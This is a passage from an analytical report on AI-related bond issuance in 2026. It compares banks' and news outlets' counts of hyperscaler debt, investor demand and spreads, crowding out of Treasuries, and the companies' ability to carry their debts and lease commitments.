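| Morgan Stanley | AI-related, worldwide | Debt | To 31 May | 236 |
| Reuters | Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle | Bonds | To 7 July | 194 |
| S&P Global | Hyperscalers, Nvidia and related companies | Bonds | About the first half | 225 |
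| S&P Global Market Intelligence | The five companies | Bonds and new shares | To 22 July | 302 |
| Goldman Sachs | AI-related, worldwide | Bonds and loans | To late July | 489 |
| Bank of America | AI-related | Investment-grade debt | To about mid-August | 309 |
| Bank of America | AI-related | Everything raised in public markets, including shares | To about mid-August | 456 |

Reuters' count is the best of these for measuring Big Tech's debt over the summer, because it names the companies and excludes shares. Goldman's count is a better guide to how much AI debt investors had to buy, since they were also buying bonds from chip makers and data-centre developers, which Reuters' count leaves out.

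Goldman's total depends on what the bank calls AI-related. It seems to include every hyperscaler bond, because Lynam's $194 billion figure matches Reuters' count of all the bonds the four companies sold. Companies can spend the proceeds of an ordinary bond on anything, and Amazon, for example, also has to pay for warehouses and deliveries.

Some AI debt is hard to assign to any company. Ehsan (2026), in *AI Is Pushing Corporate Bond Sales to an All-Time Record*, described two examples from October. In one, a vehicle managed by the investment firm Apollo would borrow to buy Nvidia chips and lease them to SpaceX, at a total cost of about $40 billion. In the other, banks and the investment firm Blackstone lined up $63 billion for a vehicle that would buy equipment from Broadcom and lease it to the AI company Anthropic. None of the five companies is the borrower in either deal, so a count of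 their bonds would miss both.

Issuance is also a gross figure, so it doesn't subtract the old bonds a company repays. A company that sells $10 billion of bonds to replace $10 billion of maturing ones adds $10 billion to issuance but nothing to its debt. This matters little for the hyperscalers, because nearly all of their new borrowing added to what they owed. Matt Brill, a bond portfolio manager at Invesco, calculated that their debt had risen by $365 billion since the end of 2024, and they sold roughly $340 billion of bonds over a similar period.

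### Growth of 52% or 974%

S&P's figure came with a growth rate of 973.7% "through midyear". If that compares the first half of 2026 with the first half of 2025, the companies sold about $21 billion of bonds in the earlier period ($225 billion ÷ 10.737 = $20.96 billion).

That starting point is believable. IESE Insight (2026), a publication of the Spanish business school IESE, reported that hyperscalers issued $109 billion of bonds in 2025, about $90 billion of it in the last four months, so they had sold only about $19 billion by the end of August. S&P was comparing a period of heavy borrowing with the last months before it began.

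Reuters reported a far lower growth rate, 79%, because it compared part of 2026 with all of 2025. But the two sources describe much the same borrowing. Reuters' $194 billion would be an increase of about 920% over the $19 billion of early 2025.

| Count | Earlier period | 2026 so far | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P Global | First half of 2025: about $21 billion | $225 billion | 974% |
| Federal Reserve | All of 2023: $130 billion | More than $680 billion | More than 420% |
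| Bank of America, investment-grade debt | All of 2025: $136 billion | $309 billion | 127% |
| Reuters | All of 2025: $108 billion | $194 billion | 79% |
| Goldman Sachs | All of 2025: $322 billion | $489 billion | 52% |

The 973.7% growth rate is a poor guide to the pace of borrowing in the second half of 2026. S&P expected $400 billion for the full year, which leaves $175 billion for the second half. That would be about twice what the hyperscalers sold in the second half of 2025, so the growth rate would fall from almost 1,000% to around 100% even if the companies kept borrowing at a similar pace.

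*In 5 Months, Big Tech Has Borrowed More Than In the Last Five Years* (Duprey, 2026) compares $159 billion of bonds from the five companies in early 2026 with roughly $150 billion from 2020 to 2024. This leaves out 2025, although the last five full years were 2021 to 2025. Replacing 2020's $40 billion with the $121 billion sold in 2025 raises the five-year total to about $231 billion, which is more than the companies had borrowed by May.

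The 2025 figures are also easy to mix up. Fortune (2026) reported that tech companies issued $108.7 billion of bonds in the fourth quarter of 2025 and nearly $300 billion over the full year, by Moody's Analytics' count. Reuters' similar figure of $108 billion covers four companies over twelve months.

Goldman may have widened its definition of AI-related issuance since early October 2025, when it had counted $141 billion for the year so far, according to Fortune (2025). To reach $322 billion by December, AI borrowers would have had to raise another $181 billion in three months. Moody's Analytics' figure for all tech bonds in that quarter would cover only 60% of that amount. Loans and data-centre projects might account for the rest, but if Goldman did widen its definition, the $489 billion is not comparable with its earlier counts.

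Estimates for 2024 vary even more. AFP described tech borrowing that year as "next to nothing". Zach Ablon, who runs Goldman's credit sales desk, recalled about $10 billion of AI-related investment-grade bonds, and IESE put hyperscaler bonds at $20 billion. But Goldman's analysts had counted $127 billion for AI-related issuers. By July 2026, AI borrowing had grown about fourfold measured from the analysts' figure, or almost fiftyfold measured from Ablon's.

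### Forecasts and the autumn totals

By autumn, $500 billion was out of date as a measure of all AI debt. The US Federal Reserve found that borrowers had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing by October, Lichtenberg reported. The figure includes public sales and Rule 144A securities, which large institutions can buy privately and resell to each other. It excludes private debt that companies place directly with investors under another exemption. In late November, EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) gave a lower market estimate without naming its source.

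As a measure of the five companies' borrowing, however, $500 billion was still much too high. Brill (2026), in *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, gave these amounts for the year on 30 November:

| $ billion | Dollar bonds | Bonds in other currencies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 63 | About 36 | About 99 |
| Alphabet | 45 | About 35 | About 80 |
| Meta | 25 | – | 25 |
| Oracle | 25 | – | 25 |
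| **Total** | **158** | **About 71** | **About 229** |

These figures were probably a month old. Brill wrote that Microsoft had issued no debt in 2026, but *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026) cited securities filings for a Microsoft bond sale. Microsoft, Oracle, Meta and Alphabet raised $50 billion plus €15 billion between 29 October and 5 November. Brill's $25 billion figure for Meta equals a single sale Meta made in April, so it excludes the company's autumn bonds.

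Adding that week's sales to Brill's total gives about $296 billion, assuming that a euro was worth $1.15 and that the total did not already include any of those sales. EconoTimes reported a range of $228 billion to $296 billion for the five companies, so its lower figure may predate that week's sales. Alphabet borrowed another 6 billion Canadian dollars on 19 November, bringing the total to around $300 billion.

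Moltzen noted that the Federal Reserve put bond sales by the largest investment-grade data-centre operators at only a little over $150 billion. That is close to the $158 billion of dollar bonds in Brill's list, so the Federal Reserve probably left out foreign-currency bonds. Its data stopped on 28 October, the day before the busy week began.

Forecasts of hyperscaler borrowing rose throughout the year, and the early ones were far too low.

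| Forecast for 2026 | Made in | Borrowers | $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst's note reported by *Fortune* | November 2025 | Hyperscalers | 100 |
| Bank of America | Before March 2026 | Hyperscalers | 140 |
| Bank of America | March 2026 | Hyperscalers | 175 |
| IESE | About May 2026 | Hyperscalers | About 300 |
| Goldman Sachs | July 2026 | The five companies | About 250 |
| S&P Global | July 2026 | Hyperscalers, Nvidia and related companies | 400 |
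| Morgan Stanley | By June 2026 | AI-related, worldwide | 570 |
| UBS | November 2025 | All technology companies | More than 900 |

The five companies have borrowed about three times the $100 billion forecast that Fortune (2025) reported a year earlier. Quartz (2026) reported that Bank of America raised its estimate to $175 billion after Amazon alone sold about $54 billion of bonds. The companies have passed that estimate too. IESE's figure of about $300 billion looks the most accurate.

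Goldman missed by less, partly because it forecast the share of capital expenditure that companies would pay for with debt. Lynam said the bank preferred this method because spending plans kept rising. It expected a share of about a third for 2026, or $250 billion if spending were $750 billion. Moody's has since forecast spending of about $800 billion for the five companies and CoreWeave, a third of which would be $267 billion. Bond sales of $300 billion would be 37.5% of that spending, so the companies seem to have relied on bonds somewhat more than Goldman expected.

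The wider forecasts are harder to judge because the definitions differ. The Federal Reserve's count passed Morgan Stanley's $570 billion forecast with two months of the year left. UBS's $900 billion forecast, which Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported, covered all technology debt, including borrowing unrelated to AI.

Goldman expected the five companies to borrow $400 billion in 2027, with another $300 billion borrowed for data-centre projects. AFP later cited a Goldman forecast of $1.2 trillion for the tech sector. The $500 billion difference could be due to the inclusion of other borrowers, such as chip makers, or to a higher forecast.

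### The $500 billion plan that Nvidia backs

Oliver describes a plan in which Nvidia would work with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, KKR and Goldman Sachs to raise $500 billion for AI data centres. This sum is not part of the borrowing that Goldman counted in July, but the two figures are easy to confuse, especially because Goldman is involved in both.

Special purpose vehicles would own the data centres, buy chips and lease computing power to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Their lenders would have a claim on the computing equipment, and Nvidia would reportedly guarantee about a quarter of the debt. If the vehicles borrowed the full $500 billion, the guarantee would cover about $125 billion.

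The $500 billion is a target for future financing, while Goldman's $489 billion is debt already issued. The borrowers are also different, since the plan's vehicles would owe the money rather than Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft or Oracle. As the vehicles sell bonds or take out loans, those amounts would belong in broad counts of AI debt like Goldman's, so adding the whole plan to such a count would count them twice.

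## Whether investors can keep buying the bonds

Ma wrote in *Fortune* in July that investors had so far bought everything the technology companies wanted to sell, but that they "may" lose their appetite. This was more cautious than the article's headline, which said the "AI debt orgy can't last forever". The supply of bonds was growing very fast, and buyers were already demanding higher spreads. The US government needed the same buyers to help fund a budget deficit of nearly $2 trillion. The Federal Reserve had also stopped buying large amounts of Treasuries (US government bonds), which left more for private investors to hold.

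Ma relied on three outside opinions. S&P saw signs of fatigue among investors, describing them as "growing leery of quickly rising leverage". The research firm Capital Economics found that if borrowing continued at its first-half pace, companies and the government would sell more bonds in 2026, relative to the size of the economy, than in any year on record outside the pandemic. Joseph Brusuelas, chief economist at the consulting firm RSM, thought demand for both kinds of debt was still strong but wrote that this "will not endure indefinitely".

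None of them said when buyers would pull back. Brusuelas even expected higher yields to keep attracting some investors.

### How much of the market AI takes up

AI's share of the bond market is a more useful guide to how much investors can absorb than S&P's growth rate of 974%. Zach Ablon of Goldman Sachs put AI-related bonds at 1% of investment-grade issuance in 2024, 7% in 2025 and 18% by early August 2026.

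Companies sold about $1.7 trillion of investment-grade bonds in the United States by the end of July, 27% more than a year earlier. *Wall Street used to worry that too much U.S. debt would crowd* (Ma, 2026) quotes that figure from a note by the market strategist Ed Yardeni. If 18% of those bonds were AI-related, AI borrowers sold about $306 billion, close to Bank of America's count for mid-August. Total sales rose by about $361 billion, so AI probably accounts for most of the increase.

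AI's share of long bonds is larger still. Ablon said AI borrowers had issued 40% of the year's investment-grade bonds with maturities of 15 years or more. The prices of long bonds react most to changes in interest rates. Ranked by that sensitivity, Amazon had risen from 20th to first among companies in the main investment-grade index, and Alphabet had risen from 86th to 18th.

Many investors limit how much of any one company's debt they hold. An insurer that caps each borrower at 2% of its bond portfolio may have to stop buying Amazon's bonds even if it thinks Amazon is safe.

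### What buyers charge

Murugaboopathy compared the bonds that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle sold in 2025 with those they sold in 2026 up to 7 July, and found that spreads had risen only slightly.

| Length of bond | Median spread in 2025, basis points | Median spread in 2026, basis points | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 years | 30 | 40 | +10 |
| 5 to 7 years | 50 | 60 | +10 |
| More than 20 years | 108.5 | 118 | +9.5 |

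An extra 10 basis points of interest on $194 billion of bonds costs the four companies $194 million a year. That is about 0.025% of the roughly $778 billion in cash that Goldman expected the hyperscalers to generate from operations in 2026.

The medians probably understate the change, though. Oracle, which has the weakest credit rating of the four, sold about 24% of the bonds by value in 2025 but only about 13% in 2026, so a larger share of the 2026 debt came from stronger borrowers. The medians also don't show changes within each year. By early October, the spread on hyperscaler bonds had risen by about 25 basis points since January, compared with 4 for the wider investment-grade market, according to a report by The Information that the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 relayed. Investors were therefore charging more for reasons specific to these companies, rather than because of worries about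 corporate debt in general.

Another sign is the new-issue concession, the extra yield a company offers on a new bond compared with its existing ones. Murugaboopathy found that the median rose from 2.25 basis points in 2025 to 12 in 2026, although the latest reading came from a single Amazon sale. That was probably the $25 billion sale in July. Ma (2026) reported in *The AI boom is increasingly built on debt* that Amazon offered an extra 18 to 21 basis points on its longest bonds in that sale.

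The investment firm Sage Advisory told Reuters that the same sale widened the spread on an existing 30-year Amazon bond by about 20 basis points. It said each very large sale had widened spreads, which then settled and partly recovered. That looks more like investors adjusting the prices they will accept than investors about to stop buying.

### Order books and losses after the sale

The drop in demand was clearer in the order books. The cover ratio is the value of investors' orders divided by the value of the bonds on sale. Apollo found that the ratio for hyperscaler bonds fell from nearly five in February to below two in July. Over the same months, the ratio for investment-grade bonds overall fell by only about half a point.

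Murugaboopathy put the cover ratios for Amazon's bond sales at 3.4 in March and 1.6 in July, while Ma put them at 3.2 and 2.5. They may have counted orders at different stages, since some investors drop out when the banks lower the yield on offer. Both sets of ratios imply a large fall in orders, from roughly $120 billion in March, when Amazon sold $37 billion of dollar bonds, to between $40 billion and $63 billion in July. The ratio fell even though Amazon offered fewer bonds in July.

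By 28 July, many buyers had lost money, at least on paper. Of 91 hyperscaler bonds issued in 2026 that Reuters could compare, 78 were trading at higher yields than when the companies sold them, and the median increase was about 22 basis points. A bond's price falls when its yield rises, and it falls further the longer the bond has to run. If the yield on a 5% bond bought for $100 rises to 5.22%, its price drops to about $98.30 with ten years left, or $96.70 with thirty. Part of the loss came from rising Treasury yields, which hurt holders of almost any bond.

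Buyers of SpaceX's bonds did much worse. Its 30-year bonds fell from 99.5% of face value on 23 June to 89.7% four weeks later, while its five-year bonds fell only from 99.9% to 97.7%, according to GlobalCapital's *Bond market could define AI's winners and losers*. GlobalCapital argued that moves in Treasuries could not be the main cause, because Amazon's long bonds had not fallen similarly. The annual cost of insuring SpaceX's debt against default also rose, from 137 to 164 basis points. SpaceX isn't one of the five companies, so its bonds are an example of what can happen to a riskier AI borrower rather than evidence about Alphabet or Microsoft.

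### The case that buyers will stay

Pension funds and life insurers have to pay people decades from now, so they like bonds that pay out over a similar period. Before 2025 they had trouble finding enough of these bonds. Ablon remembered clients waiting for somebody to issue a 30-year bond. Large technology companies with high credit ratings were close to ideal issuers for them, and Gerut reported in March that both groups seemed keen.

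Kevin SigRist, who invests North Carolina's $143 billion pension fund, told Gerut that yields near 5% were attractive, but the fund held less hyperscaler debt than its benchmark because spreads were "very, very tight". Wider spreads could lead investors like him to buy more, so rising spreads don't necessarily show that demand is running out.

By the summer, however, some insurers had bought as many of the bonds as they wanted. Ablon said that in the first quarter, about 15 insurers would each order at least $50 million of the 30-year bonds in a large AI bond sale. By the end of the second quarter, only about half as many did. Shorter bonds were easier to sell, partly because few people feel able to judge how a technology company will be doing in 30 years. But in mid-November, Baird-Remba's *Will hyperscaler debt send Treasury yields up the wall?* (2026) still described insurers and pension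 funds as turning to technology companies' debt.

The companies also sold $60 billion of bonds in currencies other than the dollar in the year to June, according to Reuters' *Banks get creative and look further afield as AI-fueled debt soars*. Amazon's €14.5 billion sale in March was the largest ever by a company in euros, and Alphabet set records in yen, sterling, Swiss francs and Canadian dollars. Ma took such sales as evidence that the dollar market was saturated. The bankers in the Reuters article described them as a way to prevent saturation, and Reuters found no sign of it so far. Both views can be right, because a company has little reason to borrow in six currencies if it can borrow everything it needs in one on good terms.

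Many of the optimists, including the bankers Reuters quoted, work for firms that earn fees from selling these bonds. SigRist and the insurers are more reliable sources because they are exposed to losses on the bonds they buy.

### Competition with the US government

The government borrows far more than the five companies do. The companies have sold about $300 billion of bonds in 2026, some in other currencies, and their total equals about 15% of a $2 trillion government deficit. The government also has to replace old bonds as they mature. If investors run short of money for bonds, government borrowing will have used much more of it than AI has.

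Ma gave no figures for the Federal Reserve's withdrawal. The withdrawal is real, but it affects Amazon and Meta only indirectly, because the Fed's big purchases after 2008 and during the pandemic were mostly of Treasuries and mortgage bonds, not company debt. When the Fed stops buying, private investors have to buy more Treasuries, which leaves them less money for everything else.

Crowding out occurs when government borrowing raises interest rates and leaves companies with less money to invest. In August, several commentators argued that AI borrowing was having the opposite effect, by raising the interest rates the government paid. Ma reported Yardeni's argument that companies would normally have to offer much higher spreads to sell so many new bonds, but spreads had hardly moved. Yardeni concluded that investors had bought corporate bonds with money that would otherwise have gone into Treasuries,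 so the government had to pay more to borrow. Jurrien Timmer of Fidelity Investments called this "reverse crowding out".

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said AI companies were "almost yield-agnostic" because they expected returns so high that borrowing costs hardly mattered to them. If so, higher interest rates would deter other borrowers long before they deterred companies such as Amazon. 华尔街见闻 reported that Federal Reserve chairman Kevin Warsh later named large technology companies' bond sales as one reason for rising Treasury yields.

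Ma's concern in July was that investors were demanding higher spreads, but Yardeni's in August was that they weren't. The two arguments are compatible only because a company's borrowing costs can rise mostly through the Treasury yield, with the spread rising only a little. *Microsoft Returns to the Bond Market to Fuel Massive Capital Spending Plans* (Atkins, 2026) gives the example of Microsoft, which sold ten-year bonds at 3.3% in 2017, with a spread of 85 basis points. In October 2026 it paid 5.55%, with a spread of only 65. Its borrowing became much more expensive because the Treasury yield had doubled, from about 2.45% to 4.9%, even though investors charged it less for risk.

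AI bonds can't explain most of that rise. Ma listed other causes, including the deficits, higher oil prices from the Iran war, and a strong economy that kept inflation up. Yardeni's best evidence was that private foreign investors had bought more US corporate bonds than Treasuries over the past year, but they may have had other reasons to prefer company debt.

The only direct estimate of reverse crowding out is small. AMRO, an economic research organisation for governments in East and South-East Asia, found that hyperscalers' bond announcements had raised the ten-year Treasury yield by nearly 4 basis points, according to Newsroom America. On $2 trillion of new government borrowing, that would add $800 million a year in interest. If the government eventually refinanced all $40 trillion of its debt at the higher rate, it would pay an extra $16 billion a year, less than 2% of what it already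 spends on debt service. The effect could be larger if each announcement adds another 4 basis points and the increases last. Reverse crowding out is probably real, but on this evidence it accounts for a minor part of the government's borrowing costs.

### The test in November

Riskier borrowers struggled first. 华尔街见闻 reported in early October that all four data-centre developers that had sold bonds rated below investment grade since July had sold them at a discount, compared with three of the ten before them. CleanSpark, which is building a data centre for Meta, sold $2.3 billion of bonds at 98.5% of face value despite offering 7.875% interest. Some banks had grown more cautious about lending to such projects, and some developers' borrowing costs were approaching the returns they needed to make, but nobody had withdrawn a major deal.

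Then Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta issued bonds in quick succession, just as investors were losing confidence in technology shares. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5% on 5 November.

| Date | Borrower | Amount | Orders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 October | Microsoft | $25 billion | – | Spreads 2 to 3 basis points wider the next day |
| 2 November | Alphabet | €6 billion | Just over €17 billion | Lower spreads than Meta paid two days later |
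| 3 November | Meta | $15 billion | – | Completed |
| 4 November | Meta | €9 billion | €53 billion | A record order book, but spreads about 1.4 times Alphabet's |
| 12 November | Alphabet | At least HK$8 billion and S$1.5 billion planned | About US$5 billion early on | Hong Kong yields 25 to 30 basis points below first guidance |

Microsoft has the highest possible credit rating but still had to pay extra to borrow long-term. Its new 30-year bonds yielded 6.25%, while a similar bond from 2017 was trading at a yield of 6.07%. The gap suggests that Microsoft offered buyers a concession of up to 18 basis points, though some of it may come from the older bond's lower interest payments.

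Orders for Meta's euro bonds came to almost six times the amount on offer, beating a European record set in 2016. This demand let Meta cut the spread on its longest bonds from about 370 basis points to 333. But Ehsan (2026), in *Meta Paid 1.4 Times What Alphabet Did to Borrow in Euros*, found that Meta paid more than Alphabet at every comparable length. Meta's spread was 263 basis points on bonds due in 2044, against 185 on Alphabet's 2045 bonds. Orders for Alphabet's bonds came to less than three times the amount on offer. Investors may have ordered more of Meta's bonds partly because they paid so much better, so the record doesn't mean that investors trusted Meta more.

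The sales in Hong Kong and Singapore dollars are the best test, because they came a week after shares fell. AsiaOne's *Alphabet's debut Hong Kong, Singapore bond sales draw about $6.4b* (2026), a Reuters report, called the order books strong. However, the banks arranging the deals accounted for HK$12.78 billion of the HK$24 billion in early Hong Kong dollar orders. Without the banks' orders, demand was about 1.4 times the minimum Alphabet was considering in Hong Kong dollars, and only about 1.1 times in Singapore dollars. Alphabet could still lower the yields, so enough investors evidently wanted the bonds. EconoTimes' *Alphabet Prices First Hong Kong and Singapore Dollar Bond Sales* (2026) reported that the yield on the ten-year Hong Kong dollar bonds fell from guidance of 5.5% to a final 5.2%.

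None of the five seems to have withdrawn a bond sale. Apple, which is not one of the five, priced $7.5 billion of bonds on the day of the sell-off (Mark, 2026, *Apple, Google, and Microsoft issue massive bond sales to fund AI expansion*). By the end of November, Brill put the average investment-grade spread in the high 70s in basis points and saw no damage to the wider market from the new debt. But investors had become choosier about data-centre deals. They preferred finished buildings to construction sites, and wanted faster repayment and stronger leases.

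The Bank of England was more worried about what would happen if something went wrong. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". This was tying financial firms more closely together, making trouble more likely to spread. The Bank also thought AI investment might be pushing up interest rates around the world, which supports a mild form of the crowding-out argument. But it found spillovers between markets had been limited so far and did not predict that investors would stop buying.

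The Bank of England expected hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, about 8% of the investment-grade total, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Ablon's share was higher, at 18%, but it covered all AI borrowers and probably only the US market. The Bank also put the hyperscalers' potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion. This is higher than the totals for commitments alone because it includes debt they have already issued as well as leases, purchases, guarantees and backup credit, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026).

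### "Not forever" is not a date

"Can't last forever" is certainly true of the growth rate. Another increase of 974% would turn the $225 billion that S&P counted for the first half of 2026 into $2.4 trillion in the first half of 2027, more than all US companies are likely to raise from investment-grade bonds in all of 2026. But borrowing can stop growing and stay very high. A slowdown in growth is no reason to think the companies will be unable to sell $300 billion or $400 billion of bonds next year.

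Amanda Lynam of Goldman estimated that the five hyperscalers had room for another $510 billion of bonds in the US investment-grade market. She based this on the market's three largest borrowers, all banks, none of which has more than $175 billion of bonds in the main index. If each hyperscaler reached that level, the five would have $875 billion between them. Her estimate implies that they already had about $365 billion, close to Sage Advisory's separate estimate of just over $360 billion.

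Since then, Alphabet has sold $25 billion of dollar bonds, Microsoft $25 billion and Meta $15 billion. Oracle also borrowed in the autumn, so at most $445 billion of room is left, not counting any freed up by maturing bonds. Goldman forecast that the five would borrow $400 billion in 2027. Raising it all in dollars would use up nearly all the room by the end of that year. If they raised 30% in other currencies, roughly their share in 2026, up to $165 billion would be left.

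Reaching the limit would be more likely to raise borrowing costs than to stop companies from borrowing. Some of Goldman's clients thought the comparison with banks was too generous, because they already owned a lot of technology shares and were wary of long-term bonds. But Lynam expected private lenders and foreign markets to supply money after the US bond market had absorbed its share of the debt, and was "not concerned about access to capital".

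The companies may not need buyers for much longer than that. Lynam expected the share of investment they fund with debt to peak in 2027, and Brill thought their borrowing needs could start to fall in 2028. If those forecasts are right, investors have to keep buying at around the current pace for another year or two. If spending keeps rising faster than expected, as it has so far, the companies could reach the limit while they still need to borrow heavily.

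Lynam said that investors cope best with heavy borrowing when they can see an end to it, and suggested that a company could reassure them by promising not to sell more bonds for a few quarters. Alphabet has instead kept borrowing, selling bonds in US and Australian dollars in August and in euros, Hong Kong dollars and Singapore dollars in November.

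## Whether the companies can carry what they owe

A company owes too much if its cash flow could not meet its payments after a plausible fall in demand. This depends on how much it would still have to pay if it stopped signing new contracts. Spending more than it earns doesn't by itself mean a company owes too much, because it may be choosing to build quickly and could slow down.

By the autumn of 2026, Amazon's free cash flow was negative over twelve months, and Alphabet's and Meta's were negative in the latest quarter. The figures below come from Rijo (2026), *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, for Alphabet; Amazon (2026) for Amazon; and Gerut (2026), *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, for Meta. Microsoft's free cash flow was still positive, according to *微软，业绩全面超预期* by the Chinese news service 财联社 (2026), which also reported the company's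 spending.

| $ billion | Period, to September 2026 | Operating cash flow | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow | Long-term debt in June | Cash compared with long-term debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 12 months | 179.5 | 159.8 | 19.7 | 98.2 | More |
| Amazon | 12 months | 168.3 | 210.7 | −42.4 | – | More |
| Meta | 3 months | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 | 83.7 | More |
| Microsoft | 3 months | – | 45.2, with finance leases | Positive | – | More |
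| Oracle | Forecast until 2029 | – | – | Negative | – | Less |

City AM made the comparison in the last column, apparently before S&P downgraded Oracle, so later bond sales may have changed it.

Alphabet's operating cash flow fell by 13% in the third quarter, to $42.3 billion, although its operating profit rose by 30%. Most of the gap came from money tied up in inventory, customers' unpaid bills and other assets, so the fall in cash flow doesn't mean the business had weakened. The slowdown in search advertising is more worrying. Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, reported that Google Search's growth slowed from 19% in the first quarter to 12% in the third. Search helps pay for the data centres, so if people ask chatbots the questions they used to type into Google, Alphabet could run short of cash even if demand for AI stays strong.

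Meta also faces $25 billion in penalties, which a New Mexico judge ordered it to pay in October over a data-privacy scandal. That is about 75% of the cash its operations generate each quarter. Meta plans to appeal.

### Three ratios

A common way to judge a company's debt is to divide it by a year's operating cash flow. In December 2025, Bank of America expected the five companies to end the year with $433 billion of debt and $577 billion of operating cash flow, a ratio of 0.75, according to *AI hyperscalers have room for ‘elevated debt issuance’* (Ma, 2025). The ratio had been 0.94 in 2023, so their debt was falling relative to their cash flow. Adding the contracts in the Nikkei total raises the ratio a great deal. The last column uses the $778 billion of operating cash flow that Goldman Sachs forecast for 2026.

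| Obligations in July 2026 | $ billion | Multiple of 2025 cash flow | Multiple of forecast 2026 cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowings | 430 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Borrowings and uncommenced leases | 1,251 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Borrowings, uncommenced leases and purchase commitments | 2,081 | 3.6 | 2.7 |

The first ratio is the best one for comparing these companies with other borrowers. It implies that they could repay all their borrowings with the cash they generate in about nine months, but only if they stopped investing. It understates the burden on a company like Oracle, which rents most of its data centres and so has large obligations that aren't counted as borrowings.

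Adding the leases corrects that, but the resulting ratio of 2.2 sounds much more alarming than the yearly payments would, because it counts up to 30 years of rent against one year of cash flow. If the companies paid the $821.4 billion evenly over 15 years, they would pay about $55 billion a year, or roughly a tenth of their 2025 cash flow.

The third ratio is the hardest to interpret. Most purchase commitments are due much sooner than the rent, so they put more pressure on cash in the next few years. But many are also next year's capital expenditure, and some are for goods the company will resell, so a ratio of 3.6 doesn't mean the companies need 3.6 years to pay what they owe.

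### What they would have to pay in a bad year

Comparing a year's payments with a year's operating cash flow is a better test. Suppose the five companies' cash flow fell back to its 2025 level of $577 billion, about a quarter below Goldman's forecast for 2026. Suppose also that they pay for leases over 15 years and purchases over four, and that a tenth of their July borrowings matures each year. The October figures use Bloomberg's count of $1.3 trillion of leases and $1.9 trillion of purchases.

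| $ billion a year | With July's commitments | With October's commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Rent on new leases | 55 | 87 |
| Purchases | 207 | 475 |
| Maturing debt | 43 | 43 |
| **Total** | **305** | **605** |
| Left from $577 billion | 272 | −28 |

In July, the companies could have absorbed this fall in cash flow and still had $272 billion left for new projects. By October, the same fall would have left them $28 billion short. They could probably have borrowed that much, since they sold about $300 billion of bonds in 2026, but they would have been borrowing in a slump to pay for equipment they no longer wanted.

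The estimate is rough and depends most on the four-year assumption. Spread over six years instead of four, October's purchases would cost $317 billion a year and leave a surplus of about $130 billion. The rent estimate is also too high for the first few years because many of the leases have not started. But the companies owed more in October than in July, so more than $43 billion a year might fall due.

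Alphabet has one of the strongest balance sheets of the five companies but also the largest commitments. At the end of September it had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments and $130.5 billion of leases that had not started, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). On the same assumptions, these would cost about $240 billion a year, which is $60 billion more than its operating cash flow over the past twelve months. That cash flow grew by 13% in the first nine months of 2026, and at that rate it would reach $240 billion in a little over two years.

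Alphabet's flexible contracts and its sales of AI chips should narrow the gap, and so far it has had no trouble raising money. In June it announced that it had raised $84.8 billion by selling new shares, including $10 billion to the investment company Berkshire Hathaway. Selling shares is a safer way to pay for data centres than borrowing. The technology analyst Luke Lango told investors that Alphabet had "a 'how do we pay for it' problem not a 'nobody wants it' problem". That seems right for now, since Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in a year, to $30.7 billion in the third quarter.

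### The rating agencies' view

Moody's gave the most reassuring judgement in July, when it said that hyperscalers still had some of the most robust balance sheets of any companies and that their investment-grade ratings faced no imminent risk, as Ma reported. In the same report, Moody's counted $1.2 trillion of off-balance-sheet deals, so it knew about the leases when it made this judgement.

But a credit rating measures how likely a company is to repay its lenders. A company can waste $100 billion on data centres and still repay every bond, with its shareholders taking the loss. Moody's also made its judgement before the commitments roughly doubled.

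Forecasts have also gone out of date quickly. Bank of America's reassurance in December assumed that capital expenditure would reach $632 billion in 2029. By October, Melissa Otto of S&P Global put the industry's spending at $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027. Bank of America had expected operating cash flow to grow faster than investment, but so far investment has grown faster.

### Why Oracle is different

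Moody's said in July that credit metrics were "still very strong for most of these companies", Axios reported. Oracle's credit is weaker. TechSpot reported that S&P had recently cut Oracle's long-term rating from BBB to BBB- and its short-term rating from A-2 to A-3. Another cut would take Oracle below investment grade. Some funds could then no longer buy its bonds, and others might have to sell them, just as Oracle needed to borrow.

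City AM put Oracle's debt at 83.9% of its capital (debt plus shareholders' equity), compared with 27.9% at Meta and 10.3% at Alphabet. Losses of about 16% of capital would wipe out Oracle's equity, while it would take losses of 72% at Meta and 90% at Alphabet. A company can run out of equity and still pay its bills, since equity isn't cash. But lenders get nervous when a company has little equity, and Bank of America expected Oracle to depend on outside money until 2029.

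An average over the five companies doesn't show this. Suppose four companies each generate $150 billion of cash a year and owe $75 billion, while a fifth generates $20 billion and owes $130 billion. Together they owe $430 billion and generate $620 billion a year, so their combined debt is a comfortable 0.69 times their annual cash flow. But the fifth company owes 6.5 times its own annual cash flow, and its lenders have no claim on the other four companies' money.

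### How far the order backlog covers the bills

The order backlog at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, which Nikkei cited in the companies' defence, has grown 26% since July, from $1.45 trillion to about $1.82 trillion. The new total combines $677 billion from Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*, $578 billion that 华尔街见闻 reported for Amazon's cloud business, and $567.7 billion from Alphabet's filing. The five companies' commitments nearly doubled over roughly the same period.

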